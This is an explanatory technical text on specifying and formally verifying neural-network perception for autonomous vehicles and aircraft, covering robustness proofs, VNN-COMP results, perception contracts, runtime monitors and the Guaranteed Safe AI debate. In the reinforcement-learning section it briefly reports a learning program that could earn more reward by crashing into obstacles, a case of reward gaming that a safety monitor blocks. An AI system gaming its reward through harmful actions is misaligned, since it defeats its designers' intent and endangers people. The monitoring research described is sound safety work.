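|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling guidelines | No, new cases arise | Yes | No |
| Majority of human viewers | Yes | Yes | No |
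| A more capable model's answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Under 8 feet tall" | No | Yes | Yes, with a measured height |

Repeated failure to specify perception in advance is good evidence that it cannot be done, and there is an explanation of why the attempts fail. Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, still described an explicit specification as "elusive" twelve years after Spanfelner and colleagues wrote. But one readable definition that gave the right answers on new streets, cameras and kinds of clothing would overturn this conclusion. In the meantime, engineers can write conditions that settle only some answers, as the height limit does, or specify the behaviour of the whole car, as Seshia and colleagues recommend.

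## Partial specifications and what verifying a network proves

Nobody has found a definition of "shows a pedestrian" that a computer can apply to pixels, so engineers have no complete specification for a pedestrian detector. They can still write partial specifications. Many of these require the detector to give the same answer for two images, such as a photograph and a very slightly brighter copy. This requirement needs no such definition because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

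### Properties that engineers can write down

The most common property is local robustness. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, it requires that

$$\text{for all } x':\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

Here $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, $\varepsilon=1/255$ lets every pixel's brightness change by one step. Engineers usually choose a labelled image that the network already classifies correctly, so the property requires the network to keep giving the correct label.

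Global robustness requires the same of every pair of nearby images, but no useful yes-or-no detector can satisfy this. An image editor can fade a street with a pedestrian into the same street without one, changing each pixel by at most one brightness step at a time. If no step may change the answer, the detector must give both images the same answer, and every other image too. Seshia and colleagues also define a version in which nearby images need only similar outputs. A detector that reports a confidence score could satisfy this version, because the score can change gradually.

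Invariance extends the idea to larger changes that should not affect the output. If $T$ moves or resizes the objects in an image, a network that only reports whether there is a car should satisfy $f(T(x))=f(x)$. Equivariance is the corresponding property for outputs that should change with the image. If the whole image shifts ten pixels to the right, the box that a detector draws around a pedestrian should shift by the same amount. Both properties need a limit on $T$, because a large enough shift pushes the pedestrian out of the image.

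Monotonicity requires that the output not fall when an input rises. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant, whose chances of approval should not fall if their income rises and everything else stays the same. The property isn't useful for pixels, since a brighter image is no more likely to show a pedestrian. It is better suited to measured quantities such as speed or distance.

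Input-output bounds require a network's output to stay in a stated range whenever its inputs are in stated ranges. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks recommend a turn based on five numbers that describe the situation, so engineers can state which recommendations would be wrong in which situations. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that this example avoids the problem of perception, because the network receives the other aircraft's position directly.

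### A proof for a network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show how a verifier works. It has two inputs, which could be the brightness of two pixels, and two hidden units. Each hidden unit applies the function $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

The network's answer is "yes" if $y$ is above 0. For the input $(0.5,\,0.2)$, the hidden units are 0.3 and 0.2, so $y=0.1$ and the answer is "yes". The task is to prove that the answer stays "yes" if each input changes by up to 0.04.

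The cheapest method carries a lowest and highest value through the network:

1. The input $x_1$ lies between 0.46 and 0.54, and $x_2$ lies between 0.16 and 0.24.
2. It follows that $h_1$ lies between 0.22 and 0.38, and $h_2$ between 0.12 and 0.28.
3. The output therefore lies between $0.22-0.28=-0.06$ and $0.38-0.12=0.26$.

These bounds are correct but inconclusive, because they include values on both sides of 0. They are too wide because they combine values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that cannot occur together. The lowest $h_1$ requires $x_1=0.46$, while the highest $h_2$ requires $x_1=0.54$.

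An exact analysis keeps the formulas instead of only the numbers. Both hidden units are positive throughout this range, so ReLU has no effect and

$$y=(x_1-x_2)-(x_1+x_2-0.5)=0.5-2x_2$$

The first input cancels out. Since $x_2$ is between 0.16 and 0.24, the output is between 0.02 and 0.18, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs at once.

If the inputs may change by up to 0.1, $x_2$ can reach 0.3, where $y=-0.1$, so the input $(0.5,\,0.3)$ is a counterexample. The formula also gives the exact limit, which is 0.05, and the answer stays "yes" for all smaller changes.

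Splitting the problem is another way to tighten the bounds. If a verifier cuts the range of $x_1$ into five equal strips and repeats the three steps for each strip, the lower bound on the output rises from $-0.06$ to 0.004. This also proves the original property. Splitting a problem until the bounds are tight enough is called branch and bound.

Larger networks are harder to verify because many of their hidden units can be either zero or positive within the range. In the example, this starts to happen when the allowed change exceeds 0.1. At 0.15, $x_1+x_2-0.5$ can be anywhere from $-0.1$ to 0.5, so the analysis needs one formula for when $h_2$ is zero and another for when it is positive. Twenty such units can produce more than a million combinations. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

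The best verifiers avoid most of these combinations by enclosing each undecided unit between straight lines. For $z$ between $-0.1$ and $0.5$, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at least 0, at least $z$, and at most the height of the line that rises from 0 at $z = -0.1$ to 0.5 at $z = 0.5$. The resulting formulas are linear, so they still capture cancellations like that of $x_1$. The verifiers split the problem only where the lines are too loose.

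### What current verifiers can decide

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the main track had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

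The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. They have only 300 neurons each, but the first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

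The table gives the winner's results on some of the image benchmarks.

| Network | Allowed change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | All pixels, slightly | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers | All pixels, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | All pixels, slightly | 66 | 0 | 6 |
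| Three traffic-sign classifiers | All pixels, by five different amounts | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

VGG-16 has 138 million weights, so size alone does not make a network impossible to verify. Other features can matter more. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights each, yet the tools left more than a third of their instances undecided. The traffic-sign classifiers correctly identify between 82 and 96 percent of German signs in ordinary tests, but no tool proved any robustness property for them.

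The YOLO benchmark is the closest to SMIRK, whose detector is also a YOLO network. It requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep reporting the same object with enough confidence. To make verification feasible, the benchmark replaces most of the network with a much smaller one and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. SMIRK's images have more than 130 times as many pixels.

The designers choose the instances in such a competition, so its percentages are not estimates of how robust networks are in general. For the vision transformers, they removed images with known adversarial examples and images for which a simple method finds a proof.

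Certified accuracy gives a better estimate. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, one such network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 percent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent for changes of 2/255. A network of the same design trained for larger changes, of 8/255, had a much lower ordinary accuracy of 57.2 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent.

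Certified accuracy, like any i.i.d. test score, also estimates how often a new image from the same distribution would pass verification.

Verifiers can contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a benchmark designed to catch unsound verifiers. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round at each step. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring each tool to output a proof that other software can check.

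### What a robustness proof leaves out

A proof of local robustness covers far more images than any test could. If each pixel of a SMIRK image can change by at most one brightness level, there are about $3^{360{,}960}$ possible versions, a number with roughly 172,000 digits. But they all look like the same photograph to a person. When a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by much more than one brightness level, and the proof no longer applies.

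The camera movements in the indoor benchmark are similarly small, around a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers that distance in half a millionth of a second. Each proof covers only movements of about this size around a stored image, so no collection of them would cover the next street the car enters.

A robustness proof takes the label as given. If a mannequin is labelled as a pedestrian, the verifier can prove that the detector will keep classifying it as one. Robustness is also useful only alongside a measure of accuracy, since a detector that always outputs "no" is robust at every image.

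Increasing $\varepsilon$ does not solve this, because the property can then require a wrong answer. Suppose a distant pedestrian in dark clothes differs from the road behind by at most five brightness steps. With $\varepsilon=5/255$, the allowed changes include making every pixel of the pedestrian match the road. Local robustness would then require the detector to report a pedestrian in an image of an empty road. The largest safe $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on the image, and may be very small in poor light.

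### Simulated scenes

Seshia and colleagues suggest measuring similarity between scenes instead of pixels. A scene description $s$ lists facts such as where each person is standing, and a renderer $R$ turns it into an image. Semantic robustness requires similar scenes to get similar answers:

$$s\approx s'\;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s))\approx f(R(s'))$$

A pedestrian's single step is a small change by this measure, however many pixels it affects.

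CAMUS also uses the scene description to supply the correct answer. If $g$ is a simulator and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of scenes it can draw, the property to prove is

$$\text{for all } s\in\mathcal{S}:\quad \Phi\big(s,\,f(g(s))\big)$$

For a pedestrian detector, $\Phi$ could require the answer "yes" whenever $s$ includes a visible pedestrian within 50 metres. The word "visible" is necessary because a scene can include a person hidden behind a van. The specification's precondition is that the simulator can draw the image, and its postcondition is that the network gives the right answer, as determined by $s$.

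Girard-Satabin and colleagues recommend separating perception from decisions. The perception network would have to recover the relevant parts of the scene description to within a set tolerance. Engineers could prove once that it does, then verify the decision-making software separately for each country's traffic rules.

The guarantee depends on the simulator. According to Girard-Satabin and colleagues, its images must look sufficiently real and its scenes must cover the situations the system has to handle. The verifier cannot check either condition, because both depend on how the simulator compares with real roads. If a simulator has only eight human figures, as in the data for SMIRK, a proof covers only those eight.

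The verifier also needs a mathematical description of the simulator, which is itself a large program. Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave this problem to later work. For their demonstration, they report verifying a network that must respond to any obstacle in the bottom half of a small black-and-white image, where each white pixel is an obstacle. But as they acknowledge, obstacles already have an exact definition here, so the demonstration avoids the main difficulty of perception.

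### Learned image generators

An image generator that is itself a neural network is easier to include in a proof, because the verifier can treat it and the perception network as one larger network. Serrano and colleagues used this method to prove limits on the error of a lane-distance estimate. The combined network had only two inputs, distance and angle, so the verifier searched a much smaller space than that of all images.

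In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added gaps of varying width to the lane marking but left the gaps out of the scene description. They gave the generator extra inputs so that it could learn to represent such undescribed variation. A proof over the range of those inputs covers whatever variation the generator has learned, but nobody has specified what that variation is.

The generator's images only approximated the originals, with an average similarity of 0.823 on a scale where 1 means identical. The originals came from a driving simulator, so the guarantee depends both on how closely the generator's images match the simulator's and on how closely the simulator's images match a real road.

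VNN-COMP now includes larger problems of this type. In one, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The images measure up to 64 by 64 pixels, and the largest combined network has 68 million weights. The 2026 winner decided 20 of the 21 instances, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. In another problem, about an aircraft steering along a taxiway, the winner proved 59 of 60 properties and refuted the other. Computation is therefore less of an obstacle than in 2020, at least when the scene has only a few adjustable inputs.

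When such a system produces a counterexample, the second network may have misjudged a good picture, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. A proof is ambiguous too, because the two networks would also agree if their errors matched. This is a real possibility in the vehicle benchmark, where developers trained the two networks together.

### Learned property detectors

Engineers can also keep real photographs and use a learned detector to define the condition. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never steers far to the left when the road bends to the right. "Far to the left" is a condition on a number, but "the road bends to the right" is a condition on pixels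 that nobody can write down. Their method has five steps:

1. People label the training images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. Engineers train a small second network, the property detector, to reproduce these labels. Its inputs are the numbers that the steering network computes in one of its last layers.
3. They record the range of each of those numbers over the training images, such as $-0.1$ to 0.6.
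4. A verifier searches these ranges for values that make the property detector answer "bends right" and the steering network output "far left". If there are none, the property holds within the ranges.
5. In the car, a monitor raises a warning whenever a number leaves its recorded range, because the proof no longer applies.

The verifier analyses only the last few layers, so the size of the rest of the network hardly matters. The recorded ranges also exclude meaningless inputs. When Cheng and colleagues instead allowed every possible combination of pixels, the verifier always found counterexamples, but they were images no camera would produce.

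The method proved that the network would not steer far left on a right-hand bend, but it could not rule out steering straight ahead. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the main reason was the network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the property detector was hardly better than chance. Such information contributes little to steering, so a steering network's last layers are unlikely to retain it.

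The guarantee depends on the property detector being right about every image, because the proof doesn't cover images where the detector misses a bend. Cheng and colleagues therefore weaken the guarantee to one that holds with probability $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that the road bends right and the detector misses it. If 10 percent of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses one in 50 of them, $\gamma$ is 0.002.

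Even if $\gamma$ is small, the images left out could be the most dangerous ones. The steering network and the property detector use the same internal numbers, so if snow makes a bend look like a straight road in those numbers, the network may steer wrongly and the detector may miss the bend. The estimate of $\gamma$ also applies only to the distribution it comes from, and Cheng and colleagues took their data from one section of a German motorway.

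The method works best when the condition differs from the network's own task. For a pedestrian detector, the condition would be "there is a pedestrian ahead", so the property detector would be a second pedestrian detector. A proof would show only that two detectors that share features agree.

### Conditions written in words

A VLM could supply such conditions without a new set of labels for each one. Let $v(x)$ be the list of numbers that a model such as CLIP computes for an image, and let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be its lists for "a road that bends to the right" and "a straight road", scaled to the same length. The image matches the first description better when

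$$(t_A-t_B)\cdot v(x)>0$$

This is a linear inequality in $v(x)$, a convenient form for a verifier. Engineers could write many conditions this way and read them easily.

Connecting $v(x)$ to the network under test is difficult. A verifier could analyse the VLM's image network as well, but these networks are very large. The smallest of the 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues tested has 63 million weights in total, several hundred times as many as the transformers in VNN-COMP. Engineers could instead train a translation from the tested network's internal numbers to the VLM's. That would make the proof easier, but the guarantee would also depend on the translation.

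In both cases, the guarantee depends on the VLM applying the words as people do. A model that associates pedestrians with crossings might match "a street with a pedestrian" to pictures of crossings and miss a person on an open road. A proof that used this condition would then not cover that person. A better VLM would make fewer such mistakes, and engineers could measure their rate for each phrase on labelled images. That rate plays the same role as $\gamma$, so it has the same limits.

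### Human performance as the requirement

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments with people to set how much an image may change. It requires that a change should not affect a network's performance if it does not affect people's. This gives engineers a definition of brittleness they can check a network against.

Hu and colleagues first used an existing formula for image quality to define how much an image has changed for a human viewer. This visual change, $\Delta_v$, runs from 0 for no visible loss of quality to 1 for the greatest loss. They then showed about 2,000 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. Some photographs had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or a change of brightness. For each alteration, they found the value of $\Delta_v$ at which people's performance began to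 drop significantly.

For frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84. Their answers stayed consistent with those they gave for the clear photographs up to 0.91. These limits give two requirements for a network:

- **Correctness:** Its accuracy on frosted images with $\Delta_v\le0.84$ must be at least as high as on the originals.
- **Consistency:** On frosted images with $\Delta_v\le0.91$, it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does under minimal frost.

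The consistency requirement can be checked without labels, because it compares the network's outputs only with each other. Checking the correctness requirement takes labels, but a network can satisfy it with low accuracy, for example by classifying a third of the original images and a third of the altered images correctly. Engineers therefore still need a separate target for accuracy.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some failures were clear, such as one standard network's drop in accuracy from 99.6 to 95.7 percent on small photographs with frost. Others were very narrow, partly because the test is stricter for networks than for people. The human limit is the point where a drop becomes statistically detectable, but a network must show with 95 percent confidence that it has no drop at all. With added noise, ResNet-50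 failed the consistency requirement because of a drop of 0.11 percentage points, which was smaller than the standard error of 0.45 points.

This method estimates an average from randomly drawn images and alterations, so unlike the other methods, it does not produce a proof. A network can meet the requirement and still miss a particular car in frost. But the method allows far larger changes than most robustness proofs do, and it works on networks of any size because it uses only their outputs.

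The guarantee depends on the formula for visual change, on the artificial frost resembling real frost, and on the people and photographs in the experiment. The limits do not carry over to other kinds of image. For the smaller, blurrier photographs of CIFAR-10, both limits for frost fell to 0.61. A maker of pedestrian detectors would therefore need new experiments using pictures of pedestrians from the car's camera.

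## Safety constraints on the whole system

Local robustness and the human-performance requirements apply to a network's outputs, but errors in those outputs are not equally dangerous. Failing to detect a pedestrian in one image does no harm at 200 metres but could kill at 25 metres. Whether the car hits someone depends on positions and speeds, which instruments can measure. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend writing the specification for the whole vehicle instead of its detector.

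### A formula for the emergency brake

Their example is an automatic emergency brake that must keep the car a minimum distance from everything around it:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big[\,\text{AV moving}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{dist}(x_{AV},x_{env})>\Delta\,\big]$$

$x_{AV}$ is the position of the autonomous vehicle (AV), $x_{env}$ is the position of an object in its environment, and $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance. The operator $\mathbf{G}$, for "globally", means that the condition in brackets holds at every moment. The formula is written in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on quantities that change over time.

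A computer can check a recorded drive against this formula by looking for any moment when the car is moving and the distance is $\Delta$ or less. A single such moment is a violation. If $\Delta$ is 2 metres, a car still rolling 1.5 metres from a pedestrian violates the formula. A car that stops 2.5 metres away satisfies it, even if the pedestrian then walks right up to the car while it is stopped.

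The formula doesn't refer to pedestrians or pixels, but it still needs work before it suits a real street. Taken literally, it forbids driving past a parked van that is a metre away, so engineers would have to limit it to objects in the car's path. A car that never moves satisfies it, which is why SMIRK's top requirement also rules out braking when no collision is imminent. A fast car cannot satisfy it if somebody steps out five metres ahead, however good the brakes are, so any proof needs assumptions about how people and other objects move.

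### From true distance to reported distance

The formula refers to the true distance, but the car has only an estimate. The link between them comes from the physics of braking. Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

$$15\times0.5+\frac{15^2}{2\times6}=7.5+18.75=26.25\text{ metres}$$

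With a margin of 2 metres, the car must start to react when the object is 28.25 metres away.

If the perception system can overestimate distances by up to 10 percent, it may report an object at 28.25 metres as being 31.1 metres away. The controller must therefore brake whenever the reported distance is 31.1 metres or less. If $d$ is the true distance to an object in the car's path and $\hat d$ the reported one, the car is safe as long as

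$$\hat d\le1.1\,d$$

This is a perception contract, a bound on perception error that is sufficient for the rest of the system to stay safe. It applies equally to a neural network, a radar or a human spotter. The contract depends on assumptions about the car. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the controller has to start braking when the reported distance is 41.4 metres.

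The contract tolerates errors that do no harm. A system that reports a cyclist as a pedestrian still satisfies it, and one that reports a distance of 20 metres instead of 28 only makes the car brake early. A missed pedestrian breaks the contract because it amounts to reporting an infinite distance, which no braking threshold can compensate for. SMIRK's requirements allow its detector to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, so a detector could meet those requirements and still break the contract.

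Like other partial specifications, the contract allows useless solutions. A system that always reports a distance of zero satisfies it, but the car would never move. Engineers can add a lower bound, such as $\hat d\ge0.9\,d$, which would prevent the car from braking for anything more than 34.5 metres away.

### What counts as an object

The contract specifies how accurate each distance measurement must be, but not which objects need one. Requiring the car to brake for every obstacle would avoid the need to define a pedestrian, but the car would also brake for harmless things, such as drain covers, which can produce false radar detections. Braking at full force for a drifting plastic bag may cause a rear-end collision, but a car that ignores plastic bags has to distinguish a bag from a child in a pale coat.

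This is still easier than defining a pedestrian, because the doubtful cases are mostly things a car could safely hit or things that are not solid, such as steam. But a perception system breaks the contract if it wrongly puts a person in either group, just as it does if it fails to detect the person.

The list of things to avoid may also be incomplete. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), whose main example is emergency braking, describes roads as an open context, an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every situation. Rueß and Burton want the car to attach a confidence level to its model of the surroundings, covering both missed objects and "ghost" objects that are not there.

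In earlier work, Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from a requirement on the whole system. They used these to decide where to search for counterexamples, and they do not regard such constraints as a specification of the network. For the brake in this example, a useful place to search would be images of objects around 30 metres away, where an error can change whether the car stops in time.

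### Proving one half and testing the other

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a general definition of a perception contract. Let $x$ be the true state of the car and its surroundings, and $e$ the conditions, such as fog. The perception system outputs $h(x,e)$, the controller $g$ turns that output into a command, and $f$ gives the next state. $R$ is a set of safe states in which the controller could always keep the car if perception were perfect. A contract $M$ assigns to each state a set of acceptable outputs, and has to meet two conditions:

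$$\text{Conformance:}\quad h(x,e)\in M(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in R,\;e\in E$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad f\big(x,g(y)\big)\in R\quad\text{for all }x\in R,\;y\in M(x)$$

In the braking example, $M(x)$ contains every reported distance up to 1.1 times the true one. Engineers can prove correctness from the braking calculation, without using any images. Conformance requires the network to meet the contract in all the conditions $E$, and Miao and colleagues note that earlier work checked it only on data. The contract therefore defines precisely what makes a detector good enough, but the evidence that a detector meets it still comes from a sample.

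Engineers have used such contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends them to an aircraft touching down on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The aircraft's state takes 6 numbers to describe and the drone's takes 12, compared with 3 for lane keeping. The analysis identifies the states and conditions in which the flight is safe, and can also find conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

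A car cannot use a contract directly while driving, because $M(x)$ depends on the true state, which the car does not know. Miao and colleagues instead work backwards from the reported output to the true states compatible with it. Under the 10 percent contract, if the reported distance is 31.1 metres, the true distance is at least 28.25 metres. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous compatible state were the true one.

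They tested this in a driving simulator on a car that follows another vehicle, using one network to find the vehicle and another to find the lane. A third network learned, from 5,000 examples, which true states could have produced each output. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately severe. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the two perception networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45.

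The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe, and the car took only 2.8 percent longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, conformance failed because the true state was outside the set of possible states that the third network predicted. On new data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car is safe whenever conformance holds, but they expect that conformance can also fail for any other method that learns the set from data.

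### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

Miao and colleagues start from data about a particular network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues start instead from the safety requirement and work out what any network would have to do to meet it. They study an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

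Their method removes the network and lets the estimates take any values at all:

1. They model the controller and the aircraft with a small number of states. In the simplest version, the aircraft is left of centre, central or right of centre, and points left, straight ahead or right.
2. A program finds every sequence of estimates that could lead the aircraft off the taxiway or past the maximum angle.
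3. Ruling out exactly those sequences gives the weakest assumption. Every network that satisfies it keeps the modelled aircraft safe, and every network that violates it does not.

The result includes requirements for single images. When the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, the only safe command is to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates produce that command, so the requirement allows the network to give any of the three, even though two are wrong and would count as errors in an ordinary accuracy test.

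The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for the simplest version and 82 seconds for a version with 303 possible estimates, whose model had 92,709 states. The size of the network does not affect the calculation time, because the method never analyses the network. For the same reason, the method cannot show that TaxiNet meets the requirements. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible and suggest using the requirements for testing and training.

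They also derived a version that refers only to the estimates, which a monitor can check while the aircraft is moving. In the simplest model, two right turns in a row from the centre line would exceed the maximum angle, so the monitor stops the system if the estimates would lead to them. A separate analysis confirmed that the modelled aircraft never becomes unsafe with this monitor. But using error rates measured on 11,108 images, it also showed that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, and that a more accurate network only delays the stop.

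An aircraft can usually stop on a taxiway without much danger, so this may be an acceptable trade-off. The guarantee also depends on a very coarse model, in which a single step moves the aircraft from the centre to the right-hand third of the taxiway.

### Constraints on a system that learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving a reward for good results, so it may crash thousands of times before it learns not to. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) places a monitor between the program and the world. An object detector finds the positions of dangerous objects in the image. The monitor uses those positions to check whether each proposed action is safe, and replaces unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones.

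The monitor's rules come from a computer-checked proof. For a vehicle moving in a straight line towards an obstacle, the rule is equivalent to

$$d-\varepsilon\;>\;vT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\varepsilon$ an allowance for perception error, $v$ the speed, $a$ the proposed acceleration, $T$ the time until the next decision and $B$ the strength of the brakes. The right-hand side is the distance the vehicle covers if it accelerates until the next decision and then brakes as hard as it can. With $v=15$, $T=0.5$, $B=6$ and no acceleration, it is 26.25 metres, as before. For an acceleration of 2 metres per second every second, it rises to 29.1 metres, so the monitor would allow a car to hold its speed at distances where it may not speed up.

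Hunt and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on four simple simulated tasks:

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another vehicle | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
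| Clear up litter among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, the program earns a reward for each piece of litter it picks up. Hitting an obstacle scatters new litter, so the program can earn more reward by crashing. The monitor prevents such crashes without any change to the reward.

The proof of safety assumes that the detector locates every dangerous object to within $\varepsilon$ and that there is a known limit on the number of objects. It also assumes that the system starts in a safe state and always has at least one safe action available, and that the models of how objects move and what the controller can do are correct.

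Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That is fair for their simulated worlds, where every obstacle looks the same and one picture of each kind was enough to train the detector. On a road, assuming that the detector works means assuming that the problem of perception is already solved. The table is strong evidence that the monitor works when perception is correct, but it provides little evidence of how often that will be.

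### Networks that drive end to end

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into steering and other commands, as in an experimental Nvidia car that Seshia and colleagues describe. The network doesn't output a distance estimate, so a contract such as $\hat d\le1.1\,d$ can't be applied to it. Its internal values may well encode the distance to a pedestrian, but nobody has identified which ones do.

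The formula for the whole vehicle still applies because it refers only to positions, and engineers can check any simulated or recorded drive against it. Proving that the vehicle will always satisfy it is harder. According to *VISION-SLS* (2026), reinforcement learning and imitation learning can handle complex visual tasks but produce controllers that are hard to certify, while most methods that offer guarantees work only for simple systems or treat perception and control separately.

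One solution is to let the end-to-end network drive and let a second system overrule it. In Hunt and colleagues' version, the learning program chose its actions from the full image, and only the monitor used the object detector. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar design called a Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a high-performance controller to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger.

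The monitor also depends on the perception contract, because it needs accurate object positions. If its detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a command to drive on. A monitor that used the same camera and similar training data would probably miss many of the same people as the driving network. Radar would fail in different situations, though it also produces false alarms.

### Guaranteed safe AI

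Some researchers want to apply the same scheme far beyond vehicles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, produced by three components. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check that the outputs meet the specification. These components correspond to the environment $E$, the property $\Phi$ and the verifier in ordinary formal verification, on a much larger scale.

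The scale makes both $E$ and $\Phi$ harder to write. For an emergency brake, harm can be described by a distance and a speed, but a general AI system could do harm in countless ways. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are difficult to formalise.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. Dickson notes, for example, that engineers could verify parts of the Perseverance Mars lander's software but had no proof that it would land safely or that a transistor would not fail.

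*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's authors, accepts that a guarantee applies only to a model. It argues that the model does not have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that could really happen. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without giving the exact temperature. The perception contract relies on the same idea, because "at least 28.25 metres" is enough for the brake to work.

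The reply treats harm similarly. Engineers would list states the system must not enter, which is easier than describing everything people value. The reply adds that the verifier does not have to prove an advanced controller safe over a long period. If a simpler backup controller can always recover from the current state, the verifier only needs to check that it will still be able to recover a few moments later.

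A sound model's usefulness depends on how much it has to allow for. Suppose parked vans could hide a pedestrian until the car is 10 metres away. A sound model has to assume that somebody may step out at every van. With the same reaction time, brakes and 2-metre margin, the car could drive at no more than 26 kilometres per hour. If a pedestrian could appear 5 metres ahead, the limit would be 13 kilometres per hour. The car would be guaranteed to stop in time at these speeds, but most drivers would not accept them. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can avoid being too cautious to be useful.

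The same critic supports monitoring a system in use, but thinks monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were believable. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the model fits the world, and a monitor can test whether it does. The greater difficulty for a car is that the monitor also relies on sensors. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from both the prediction and the observation, so the two match.

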